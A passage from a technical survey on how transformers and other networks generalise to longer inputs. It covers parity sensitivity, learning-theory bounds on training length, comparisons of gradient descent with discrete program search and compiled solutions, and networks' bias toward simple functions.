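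Later methods generalised to much longer inputs. Sean McLeish and colleagues (2024) gave each digit a position encoding that counts from the start of its own number, and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on at most 20 digits. Hanseul Cho and colleagues (2024) gave digits of the same place value the same encoding, and went from 30 digits in training to 200 in testing. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. Although training supervised only the final answer, the method generalised better than the baselines on tasks such as addition, parity and copying.

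Nayoung Lee and colleagues (2025) used self-training. In each round, their model solved sums slightly longer than those it had trained on, and its answers became training data for the next round. It went from adding 10-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers with no sign of levelling off. This isn't quite the same test as training only on short sums, because the model only had to generalise a little way in each round and had trained on long sums by the end. However, nobody had given it the answers to those long sums.

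General-purpose methods still do not work reliably on longer inputs. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained transformers of three sizes with nine position encodings on binary sums up to size 32. None of the 27 combinations stayed above 90% accuracy up to size 256. In the successful cases, researchers built in something about addition, such as which digits line up or which column comes first. Gradient descent then only had to learn how to handle one column and apply that to every column, which it can do.

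### Why parity solutions are hard to hit

In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak worked out by hand how a transformer can compute the parity of all bits at every input length, but they failed to reach such a solution by gradient descent. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this failure using average sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Average sensitivity is n for the parity of n bits and 1 for reporting the first bit, and it grows like √n for a majority vote.

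Changing one bit reverses the parity of an input but has only a tiny effect on attention's averages, so a transformer has to magnify that effect to compute parity. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a list of activations by their spread, which magnifies them greatly when the spread is tiny. But this also magnifies the effect of errors in the network's parameters.

A toy formula illustrates the problem. If k of n bits are 1, their average is k/n, and cos(w × k/n) with w = πn is 1 for even k and −1 for odd k. On a string of 100 ones, making w 1% too large changes the answer from 1 to −1, and on a string of 10,000 ones, an error of 0.01% does the same.

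Hahn and Rofin prove that something similar happens in every sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity. They move all the parameters except the position encodings a small distance in a random direction and measure the average squared change in the output. For outputs of 1 and −1, as the inputs get longer, this change approaches a limit of at least about the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, however small the move. For parity this ratio is 1, the same error as a network that always outputs 0. For a majority vote it is 1/√n, which approaches 0 as n grows. Solutions to parity on long inputs are therefore isolated, with error rising steeply around them, and a network whose parameters are slightly off from a perfect solution will fail once the strings are long enough.

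In their experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the minima for parity became steadily sharper as the strings got longer, while those for less sensitive functions were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little. During training on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped. When the model wrote down a running parity, each step depended on only a few symbols, and sharpness stayed low at around 300 bits.

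The theorem describes the region around a solution but doesn't cover the path that gradient descent takes, so it suggests that the failure is likely but doesn't prove it. It also concerns very long inputs, while Altabaa and colleagues ran into trouble on short ones. Their transformers got only 50% to 59% of a large training sample right on the parity of 8-bit strings, of which there are 256. Hahn and Rofin did train transformers on longer strings, but they discarded the runs that didn't converge. Some of the difficulty therefore arises on inputs too short for the theorem's result about sharpness to matter.

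### How long the training strings have to be

Most theorems on length generalisation are about what an ideal learner could infer, not about gradient descent. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold described a learner that lists all possible rules and returns the first that fits the data. Only finitely many wrong rules come before the right one, and each of them makes a mistake on some string. Once the data include all strings up to a sufficient length, the learner finds the right rule and keeps it, but Gold's result doesn't specify that length.

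In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study how long the training inputs must be, given the rule's complexity, for a learner to find a rule that works at every length. Their learner has unlimited computing time and always picks the simplest rule that fits. For finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number c of internal states, strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough. Parity needs two states, so all strings of up to two bits identify it. The 2,046 strings of up to ten bits, together with the empty string, identify any rule that an automaton with six states or fewer can compute. A rule that matches parity only up to ten bits also fits those strings, but it takes more than six states, so the learner prefers plain parity. A preference for rules with few states thus decides between rules that fit the data equally well, though a transformer may rank rules quite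 differently.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an ideal learner for transformers. The learner receives the correct output for every input up to length n/2. Among the transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it chooses one that is nearly as simple as possible, based on the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and any attention between distant positions that depends on position alone. Suppose a single bounded algorithm that uses positions only locally or periodically solves the task at all lengths. Then, for large enough n, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. This works for much the same reason as Gold's argument, because only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be chosen, and each wrong one gives a wrong output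 on some string, which rules it out once n/2 reaches that string's length.

To show which tasks qualify, they extended C-RASP, a relative of RASP-L whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can check whether "ab" occurs in a string by marking each b that directly follows an a, counting the marks, and testing whether there is at least one. Copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers don't qualify, because a permitted algorithm can pass at most a constant times log n bits from the first half of an input of length n to the second. Copying a string of a thousand random bits requires passing all thousand.

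The predictions matched the results of real training. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, they had C-RASP programs for 13 and proofs that none exists for the other 4. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the 4. One of the tasks they failed looks trivial. The model only had to track whether the last letter other than e was a b, which an automaton can do with two states. However, Huang and colleagues chose their training settings by performance at lengths up to 100, so only the strings longer than that were a fully independent test.

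Huang's theorem, like Gold's, gives no figure for the necessary length. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (March 2026), Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no general formula for it can exist. For C-RASP programs with two or more layers, the length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. They showed how to turn any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its letters solve the equation. If the length had a computable bound, checking every string up to that bound would settle whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for all equations.

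| Rules to be learned | Length of training strings that suffices |
|---|---|
| Automata with c states | 2c − 2 |
| One-layer C-RASP programs with precision T | on the order of T² |
| Programs equivalent to fixed-precision transformers | exponential in the program's size |
| C-RASP programs with two or more layers | no computable bound |
| Context-free grammars | no computable bound |

Real computers have fixed precision, so the exponential bound is closer to practice, and Yang and colleagues show that some programs do need strings that long. They argue that if an ideal learner faces such limits, gradient descent on limited data must do worse. That holds for guarantees that cover every program of a given size, but gradient descent could still find the right rule early for the tasks people care about.

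### A few long strings or many short ones

An ideal learner that sees every string up to some length needs an impossible amount of data. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) instead consider random samples and ask whether a fixed total number of symbols should go to more strings or longer ones.

One task is to report whether all the letters of an alphabet have appeared. With 15 letters, the answer is always "no" for strings of 14 or fewer, so even a million of them give the learner no example of "yes". If all letters are equally likely, a string of 15 contains every letter about 3 times in a million, and a string of 50 does about 60% of the time.

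A transformer with fixed precision and no position encodings behaves like an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. Suppose the longest path through its states has C steps, and each random letter from an alphabet of size s has at least a 1 in s chance of moving it forward. For s = 2 and C = 10, the theory guarantees only that 1 in 1,024 strings of length 10 reaches the end of the path. At length 20, the guaranteed share is 59%, so doubling the length cuts the required number of strings by a factor of about 600. Lengthening the strings further helps little, because most already reach the end.

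Henry and colleagues also trained transformers in the ordinary way and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. Training on longer strings often reduced the number of strings needed, much as the theorem predicted, and more complicated target rules required both longer strings and more of them. The agreement is qualitative because the theorem's constants are too large to give useful numbers.

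None of these theorems describes how gradient descent behaves. Chen, Huang and Yang assume an exhaustive search for a simple rule that fits the data. Henry and colleagues assume a learner that finds some transformer that fits the sample perfectly, for instance by drawing parameters at random until a set fits. They regard random drawing as an imperfect stand-in for the bias of real training, which also favours solutions that occupy a lot of parameter space.

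### Seven theories against experiments

Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the behaviour of trained transformers. To measure length generalisation, they trained models on input sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using 16 tasks for which they could compare predictions with outcomes. They counted a task as solved if any of their models kept a score above 90%. For most tasks, they adjusted this score for guessing.

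| Theory | How it pictures a transformer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | programs that count symbols | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free languages | attention to a single earlier position | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | shallow circuits that can't count | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | shallow circuits that can count | 8 of 16 |
| MPC | many machines exchanging limited messages | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | a narrow channel from earlier to later text | 8 of 16 |
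| Sensitivity | Hahn and Rofin's account | 5 of the 6 it covers |

The transformers failed on 10 of the 16 tasks, so predicting failure every time would have scored 10. Only C-RASP clearly beats that baseline, along with sensitivity on the few tasks it covers. Predictions of failure were generally far more reliable than predictions of success, because a task usually counts as easy under a theory if someone can construct a transformer that solves it, and training may never find that transformer.

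C-RASP's predictions were wrong for some tasks. One task requires finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and reporting what followed it. C-RASP can only count, so it predicted that transformers would fail, but they generalised with 5 of the 27 combinations of size and encoding. It also predicted success on two bracket-matching tasks with limited nesting, but the transformers failed on longer inputs.

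Several failures came more from training than from limits on what a transformer can represent. Small transformers couldn't learn to check whether a given connection appears in a list of connections, which only requires searching the list. They learned it once training gave them feedback on every connection instead of just the final answer. The choice of position encoding also mattered a great deal, and no encoding worked for every task. On one bracket-matching task, transformers generalised only without position encoding, and only in one run out of five.

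### Puzzles of growing size

The same kind of test started a public argument about language models in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they hadn't reached their length limit. Giving them an algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help much.

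The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen objected that the largest puzzles required more text than the models were allowed to produce. At ten tokens a move, 15 disks take about 330,000 tokens, and the limit for some models was 64,000. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models wrote correct ones. The study also included river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat has to ferry pairs of people across under certain rules. Lawsen pointed out that some of these have no solution and that the study had marked the models wrong on them.

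These objections discount part of the evidence, but they don't explain the failure at 10 disks, where the moves would fill only about 10,000 tokens, or the failures on a river crossing that can be solved in 11 moves. Accumulated errors could explain the failure at 10 disks. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes the 1,023 moves for 10 disks without an error only 36% of the time, and the 32,767 moves for 15 disks practically never. A model that knows the algorithm but sometimes makes mistakes could therefore score zero on whole solutions. Accumulated errors are a less plausible explanation for the failures on the short river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training.

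Altabaa and colleagues' tests from October 2026 used simpler tasks than these puzzles, but they isolate the effect of written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the five language models tested on sizes up to 128 reliably solved only two tasks, both of which amount to finding a single item in a list. They failed on long majority votes, which small transformers trained for the task had learned. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, solved most of the tasks at every size tested. The exceptions included binary addition and bracket matching, though the unusual answer format probably explains the bracket-matching result.

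## Gradient descent compared with other ways of searching

A network may fail on long inputs because of its design, too little data, or a poor search for its parameters. Some experiments isolate the search by keeping the set of candidate solutions fixed and changing only the search method. On small, exact problems, gradient descent usually did worse than the other methods. Other experiments traced part of the failure to the objective, the number that training is meant to minimize. A stronger search doesn't help if a flawed solution scores better than the correct one, because it only finds the flawed solution faster.

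### Four solvers, twelve programs

*TERPRET* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) made the most direct comparison. It introduced a language for describing a simple computer whose program is a list of blanks, each with a few possible fillings. A blank might be the symbol a Turing machine writes when it reads a 1 in its second state. Software then translated the same description, together with 5 to 16 examples of inputs and outputs, into a problem for each of four solvers.

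Three of the solvers treat the blanks as discrete choices. Z3 looks for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints, Gurobi solves systems of linear inequalities in whole numbers, and SKETCH, a program synthesis system, fills holes in partly written programs. Gradient descent needs slopes, so for it Gaunt and colleagues replaced each choice with probabilities. The machine might write 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, and later steps work with that mixture. The loss measures how improbable the correct outputs are. A run succeeds if the probabilities settle on a definite program that fits every example.

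One task was to find a Turing machine program that subtracts 1 from a binary number, using two working states and three symbols. The program's table has six entries with 27 options each, so there are 27⁶, or about 390 million, possible programs. Gradient descent found a correct one in 1 run out of 20, and in 5 out of 20 with the best of 120 settings. Each run took almost three minutes per thousand steps. Z3 solved the task in 1.6 seconds and SKETCH in 3.3 seconds.

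| Machine and task | Possible programs | Gradient descent, plain | Gradient descent, best settings | Gurobi | Z3 | SKETCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert bits | 10⁴ | 100% | 100% | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Turing machine: put a 0 in front | 10⁹ | 60% | 100% | 17 s | 0.9 s | 2.6 s |
| Turing machine: subtract 1 | 10⁹ | 5% | 25% | 192 s | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Circuit: swap two bits if a third is 1 | 10¹⁰ | 0% | 0% | 2.5 s | 0.7 s | 2.7 s |
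| Circuit: add two bits and a carry | 10¹³ | 0% | 0% | 38 s | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Circuit: add two-bit numbers | 10²² | 0% | 0% | 13,077 s | 174 s | 355 s |
| Basic blocks: read an array entry | 10¹⁴ | 15% | 50% | 98 s | 14 s | 4.3 s |
| Basic blocks: subtract 1 from each entry | 10¹⁹ | 0% | 5% | failed | failed | 559 s |
| Basic blocks: read a linked list | 10³³ | 0% | 0% | failed | failed | 5,493 s |
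| Assembly: read an array entry | 10¹³ | 20% | 90% | 3.6 s | 11 s | 3.8 s |
| Assembly: subtract 1 from each entry | 10²⁰ | 0% | 0% | failed | failed | 69 s |
| Assembly: read a linked list | 10²⁹ | 0% | 0% | failed | failed | 17 s |

SKETCH solved all twelve tasks within the four-hour limit. Z3 and Gurobi solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six at least once. Gradient descent got many restarts and tuned settings, while the other solvers got one untuned run per task. Gradient descent did worst on circuits. With five times as many steps, 1 run in 2,400 found the swapping circuit and 3 in 2,400 found the one that adds two bits and a carry.

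The programming language also affected search speed. Basic blocks and assembly code can express the same programs, but basic blocks allow a branch after every instruction, while assembly code runs instructions in order unless it reaches a jump. SKETCH solved the linked-list task over 300 times faster in assembly.

### How gradient descent gets stuck

Gaunt and colleagues also built a problem that shows one way gradient descent fails. In a ring of K bits, the first bit is 0 and every two neighbours must have even parity, meaning they are equal. The only solution is all 0s, and copying the first bit around the ring finds it. Plain gradient descent from 100 random starts succeeded every time for K = 4, in 53% of runs for K = 8, in 14% for K = 16, and never for K = 32 or more.

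Let μ be the current probability that some bit is 1. Suppose that its left neighbour has settled on 0 and its right neighbour on 1. The bit agrees with the left one with probability 1 − μ and with the right one with probability μ, so it contributes

−log(1 − μ) − log μ

to the loss. This is lowest at μ = ½, where the two slopes cancel. The right neighbour doesn't move either, since a bit at ½ agrees equally well with 0 and 1. Training therefore ends with blocks of 0s and blocks of 1s, and an undecided bit at each boundary. There are at least 2^((K−1)/2) such traps, or about 46,000 for K = 32.

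This failure differs from the one with hidden parity sets, where the gradient contains almost no information about the answer. Here the gradient is large enough, but it only brings neighbours into agreement, and the blocks that form first may disagree with each other. Adding noise and tuning the settings raised the best success rate to 100% for K = 16 and 70% for K = 32, but nothing worked for K = 128.

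Extra resources helped gradient descent but slowed SKETCH. Gradient descent built a NAND gate (an AND gate followed by a NOT gate) in 36% of runs with two gates and two wires, the minimum needed, and in 60% with three of each. The table probably understates what gradient descent can do, because the twelve tasks allowed only the minimum resources, whereas neural networks usually have far more parameters than a small program needs. Gaunt and colleagues note that a neural network built by other researchers had solved problems that their own method couldn't, and they suspect that redundancy was one reason.

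They also call their setting a minimal version of program synthesis, in which the main difficulty is searching for a program that fits a few examples. Success in that setting is weak evidence about learning from millions of photographs or sentences. The discrete solvers don't scale easily either. None of the four could find a program for merging two sorted lists, which has about 10¹⁰³ candidates, even in 40 hours.

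### Guessing the weights

Some popular tests for recurrent networks in the 1990s were easier to solve by guessing than by training. The tests required a network to remember something over many time steps, and researchers had used them to promote new training methods. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (1996) that drawing all the weights at random until a network worked could solve them faster. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio reported in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (1999) that guessing often beat more complex methods, although they didn't consider it "a reasonable learning algorithm".

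Guessing works when solutions are common. If one in a thousand random settings solves the task, guessing takes a thousand tries on average, however rough the loss is. But gradient descent has to trace the error back through every time step. If each step shrinks the signal by a tenth, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then chose a task that guessing couldn't solve quickly, and an LSTM trained by gradient descent solved it. An LSTM's memory cells pass their contents on almost unchanged, so the error signal survives. The earlier failures had therefore come from the combination of gradient descent with a particular architecture. Guessing, by contrast, gets exponentially slower as more weights have to be right. (It has since found another use on small image tasks, in studies of which functions networks favour.)

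Chance also played a large part in the success of the Neural GPU, which Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced in 2015. This network repeatedly applies the same small operation to a grid of memory cells. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, their best models added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error in tests. But Kaiser and Sutskever had trained hundreds of models for each task, with different settings and random seeds, and few of those trained on multiplication generalised. Selecting the ones that did is a form of guess-and-check in which gradient descent produces each guess.

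In 2016, Eric Price, Wojciech Zaremba and Sutskever found that even a model with near-perfect results on 100-digit decimal multiplication could fail on 2 × 2 when a long row of zeros preceded each 2.

### Searching for the shortest description

Another approach changes the objective as well as the search method. It uses the minimum description length principle, which minimises the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. A network that memorises its data needs fewer bits to encode the data but more to describe the network itself.

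*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) measures a network's length by encoding its units, connections and weights, with each weight written as a fraction. In this code, 2/5 takes 13 bits, while the smaller number 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes 57. The usual penalties on weights, L1 and L2, add up their absolute values or their squares, so they would treat 0.02234 as the simpler of the two.

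This total length has no useful slope, so Lan and colleagues searched by imitating evolution. Their method picks two networks at random and replaces the worse one with a slightly changed copy of the better one. Each run had 125,000 networks and 25,000 generations, or about three billion copies to evaluate. The search found small networks that count exactly. Lan and colleagues proved that these networks are right at every length for strings of n a's followed by n b's, and for several related patterns.

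The evolutionary search also found an exact network for addition, after training on only 100 examples. The best of 84 kinds of standard recurrent network, trained by gradient descent on the same examples, got 74.9% of the test right. But the evolutionary search didn't find a perfect network for matching two kinds of bracket, which requires a stack. The experiment changed the architecture, the objective and the search method at once, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

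Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) held the architecture fixed in a later study, *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They built an LSTM by hand that correctly handles strings of n a's followed by n b's for every n, by keeping the number of a's minus the number of b's in one memory cell. They then trained the same architecture by gradient descent with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best trained network handled strings up to n = 72, although the training data stopped at n = 21, and failed at n = 73 because its count drifted.

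The hand-built and trained networks had the same standard loss, 0.358, because a counter that drifts slowly makes no mistakes on strings of up to 21 a's. Another trained network scored slightly better, at 0.357, but generalised worse. Adding an L2 penalty strongly favoured the wrong network, because the hand-built one uses large weights to open and close its gates fully. The lowest score near the hand-built network was about 37,000, compared with 42 near the trained one. Description length favoured the hand-built network, at about 3,900 compared with 5,900 for the trained one. Lan and colleagues caution that they could examine only small regions around each network, so better or worse networks may lie elsewhere.

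### Starting from the right answer

A known solution can show whether the objective is wrong or the search is weak. If a search that starts at the solution moves away from it and the score improves, the objective is wrong. If training from random weights ends with a worse score than the known solution, the search is weak.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) found the first kind of failure on six small artificial languages. They started from networks that solve each language perfectly. With an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or neither, evolutionary search moved to networks that did worse on new strings. So did gradient descent on the three languages where they could use it. For the strings of a's and b's, evolution without a penalty shortened the encoding of the training data by 44 bits but lengthened the encoding of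 the network by 291 bits, so a search that minimized the total description length would have rejected the change.

The correct network did not always have the lowest description length either. On the language with two kinds of bracket, the search found a network 252 bits shorter than the perfect one, but its predictions on new strings were 2% worse. With the amount of data used, getting the rule exactly right didn't save enough bits to offset the longer network.

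For transformers, a compiler can supply the known solution. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a programming language whose programs compile into transformer weights. Its parity program passes a running result one position further in each layer, applies the same seven rules everywhere, and works at every length given enough layers. The paper also compiles programs for addition and for SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and the compiled models made no errors on either.

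Ordinary training on parity didn't find the seven rules. The trained transformers behaved like a program that counts all the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd. They could handle some strings longer than the 20 bits in training, but not strings with more 1s than they had seen. The counting program needs 31 rules for the training data but only one layer, so anyone who assumed that training favors programs with few rules would have predicted the wrong outcome. Training on SCAN also failed, even with 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers.

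When Shaw and colleagues trained part of the network on the internal states of the seven-rule program, it did learn to generalise to longer strings. They also proved that training of this kind, with a penalty on large weights, preserves a compiled solution only if every rule, and every condition within a rule, affects some answer in the training data. Otherwise the penalty can shrink weights that matter only for inputs outside the training data.

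The same team then looked for an objective that gradient descent can use. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed a smooth version of description length that gives short codes to weights clustered around a few values. They applied it to parity:

| Starting weights | Objective | Length of the network | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on unseen lengths |
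|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | standard loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2,800,000 bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | description length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The correct network scores far better on the objective than the one that training found, so the failure here comes from the search. In a simpler test, training from random weights again ended with a worse score than a hand-set solution. The learned code was built around a single cluster of weight values instead of several narrow ones, which Shaw and colleagues suggest as one possible cause. A different optimiser, or a different smooth version of the objective, might avoid this.

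Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compared compiled and trained versions of graph algorithms in *Mind The Gap*. On graphs larger than those in training, trained networks averaged 95% on breadth-first search and 12% on depth-first search. Breadth-first search explores all neighbours of a point at once, while depth-first search follows one path to its end before backing up. Making the training examples for the two equally long or equally simple didn't close the gap. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that gradient descent learns parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones, which fits the one-layer shortcut for parity. When they continued training from a compiled solution, the network sometimes drifted away from it, depending on the order of the data.

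### Trying every program

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search method that doesn't use gradients and is guaranteed to find a solution whenever a program can produce one and a computer can check it. In round k of the search, it runs every program of length l, up to k bits, for 2^(k−l) steps, so a program one bit shorter gets twice as many steps. If no program is the beginning of another, round k takes at most 2^k steps in total.

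Suppose the right program has 20 bits and needs 1,000 steps, including the check. The search finishes by round 30, when a 20-bit program gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps. All the rounds up to then take fewer than 2³¹ steps in total, or about two billion, which an ordinary computer can run in seconds. For a program of length l and running time t, the search takes at most about 4 × 2ˡ × t steps. Theorists call the method optimal up to a constant because, for a given program, the factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem gets, though for a 100-bit program that factor is about 10³⁰.

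Jürgen Schmidhuber used a version of this search on neural networks in 1997, with programs that write out a network's weights. One network had to count how many of its 100 inputs were on, and was given three training examples, each with three inputs on. The search found a short program that sets every weight to 1, which is correct for all inputs. Gradient descent could not have found this solution from the same examples, because the slope for a weight is zero if its input is never on, so at most nine of the 100 weights would have moved.

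Levin's search does not need suitable slopes, and it favors short, fast programs. Together, these properties are most of what Furman's hypothesis attributes to deep learning. But Levin's search does not learn from earlier searches. Finding a thousand-line program takes the same exponential amount of computation whether or not the computer has already solved many similar problems.

### Models that propose programs

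A trained model can provide that experience. Suppose a program consists of 20 choices with ten options each, so a blind search has 10²⁰ programs to search through. If a model gives the right option a probability of 70% at every choice, sampling programs from the model finds the right one in about 1,250 tries on average (1/0.7²⁰). In Levin's terms, the model has shortened the program from 66 bits to about 10.

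Gaunt and colleagues expected machine learning to contribute most to program synthesis by treating synthesis as pattern matching over large amounts of data. In the same year, Matej Balog and others built DeepCoder, a network that uses example inputs and outputs to predict which operations the program will contain. Language models trained on code can now propose complete programs.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, puts a language model inside an evolutionary loop. The system stores programs with their scores and gives the language model some of the better ones to modify. It then runs the new programs, scores them automatically and stores the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

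AlphaEvolve leaves the language model's parameters unchanged while it searches. In January 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, described a system that uses gradient descent during the search as well as in the model's earlier training. The system trains the model by reinforcement learning on the single problem to be solved, so every scored attempt can improve the next proposals. It improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős.

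At Ndea, the company he founded with Mike Knoop in 2025, Chollet is pursuing what he calls symbolic descent. It would replace the fitted curve with the smallest symbolic model that explains the data, and gradient descent with a search designed for such models. He still expects neural networks to guide that search, because the number of possible programs grows too fast for an unguided one. A fair test would give both methods the same tasks and examples, as Gaunt's did, but the tasks would also require the knowledge that large networks acquire from data.

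The hybrids support part of Chollet's argument. Their output is an explicit program, and they rely on discrete proposals and exact tests where there is no useful gradient to follow. A language model can also write down an algorithm that it doesn't reliably carry out itself, as the Tower of Hanoi programs showed. But the hybrids depend just as much on what gradient descent has already found. Without a trained model to suggest plausible changes, the outer loop would have to search exponentially many programs.

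The outer loop also needs a way to score programs, and for many tasks nobody can write an automatic test. Even a program that passes a finite set of tests may still be a shortcut. But an explicit program allows a stronger check than running it on more inputs. For example, multiplying out AlphaEvolve's 48 products algebraically proves the method correct for every pair of 4 × 4 matrices.

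## Which functions networks favour before and during training

A network that fits all its training examples may have learned a general algorithm or a shortcut, depending on its inductive bias. Researchers have measured this bias in trained networks and in networks with random weights, and much of it exists before training begins. It resembles a preference for short programs but is not the same, because a short program can compute parity, yet networks do not favour that function.

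### One network, two sets of labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They then replaced the labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted both versions perfectly:

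| Labels | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

An Inception network trained on correct labels reached 85.75% test accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Random labels took only a small constant factor longer to fit. On the much larger ImageNet collection, another version of Inception learned 95.2% of about a million random labels. The usual protections against memorising don't explain the good result with correct labels, because these runs didn't use them. Adding a penalty on large weights raised test accuracy to only 86.03%, and training on randomly cropped copies raised it to 89.31%.

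The earlier formula for a finite class of N rules can be rearranged to bound the error after m examples at roughly (ln N)/m. A class that can fit every labelling of 50,000 photographs in ten categories contains at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions, so the bound is at least 2.3, or 230%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The bound is also the same for both sets of labels, although the actual errors were 14% and 90%.

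A network needs few parameters to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues describe one that can fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each with 2n + d parameters, or 103,072 for 50,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. It reduces each input to a different weighted sum, and its n hidden units switch on one after another as that sum rises. The input with the lowest sum activates only one unit, whose coefficient can be set to produce the right label. The next input also activates a second unit, whose coefficient can be set to correct the first unit's output to the right label, and so on.

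*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why good generalisation can't be due to gradient descent reaching only a small part of the huge class of functions. If the reachable part were small, training would have failed to fit the random labels. Gradient descent can evidently reach functions that generalise badly, but it returns better ones when the labels have a pattern. The bias must therefore rank functions without excluding many of them.

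### Weighting programs by length

Solomonoff induction, the ideal learner in Furman's hypothesis, gives each program of length l a prior probability of 2⁻ˡ, as if each bit were chosen by a coin toss. Let M(x) be the probability that the output of a program chosen this way begins with the string x. After seeing x, the learner predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

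A rule that stops at some length usually takes more bits to describe, because the program has to specify where the rule stops and what happens after that. Solomonoff induction therefore favours the carry rule over the same rule cut off at three digits. Its guarantee has a short proof. If a program of k bits computes the true probabilities μ, that program alone contributes 2⁻ᵏμ(x) to M(x). Taking logarithms shows that Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by at most about k bits. For k = 1,000, the extra loss over a million predictions averages at most about 0.001 bits per prediction.

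The learner's preference is closely tied to Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. No program can compute K(x) for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. But the second program might be only a few thousand bits long, so the string it prints would have a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, a contradiction.

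No general method can compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, because we can't always tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually print x. Any program that does print x gives an upper bound on K(x), so researchers use compression methods as a stand-in. A common choice is Lempel–Ziv complexity, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear as one reads a string from left to right. Some researchers have also trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction.

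### Drawing weights at random

A network with seven input bits has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 output bits describes everything it does. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Fewer than 2⁶⁴ of them can be produced by a program shorter than 64 bits, so picking strings uniformly at random would yield one of these less than once in 10¹⁹ tries.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights for a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, up to 10 billion times, and recorded the function each draw produced. If every function were equally likely, the chance of any function appearing twice would be about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁸. The random networks instead produced some functions repeatedly, and all the common ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity.

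The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1.1% of draws and the thousandth in about 0.001%. If the formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although 10 billion draws can only show the top ten or so of those orders. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

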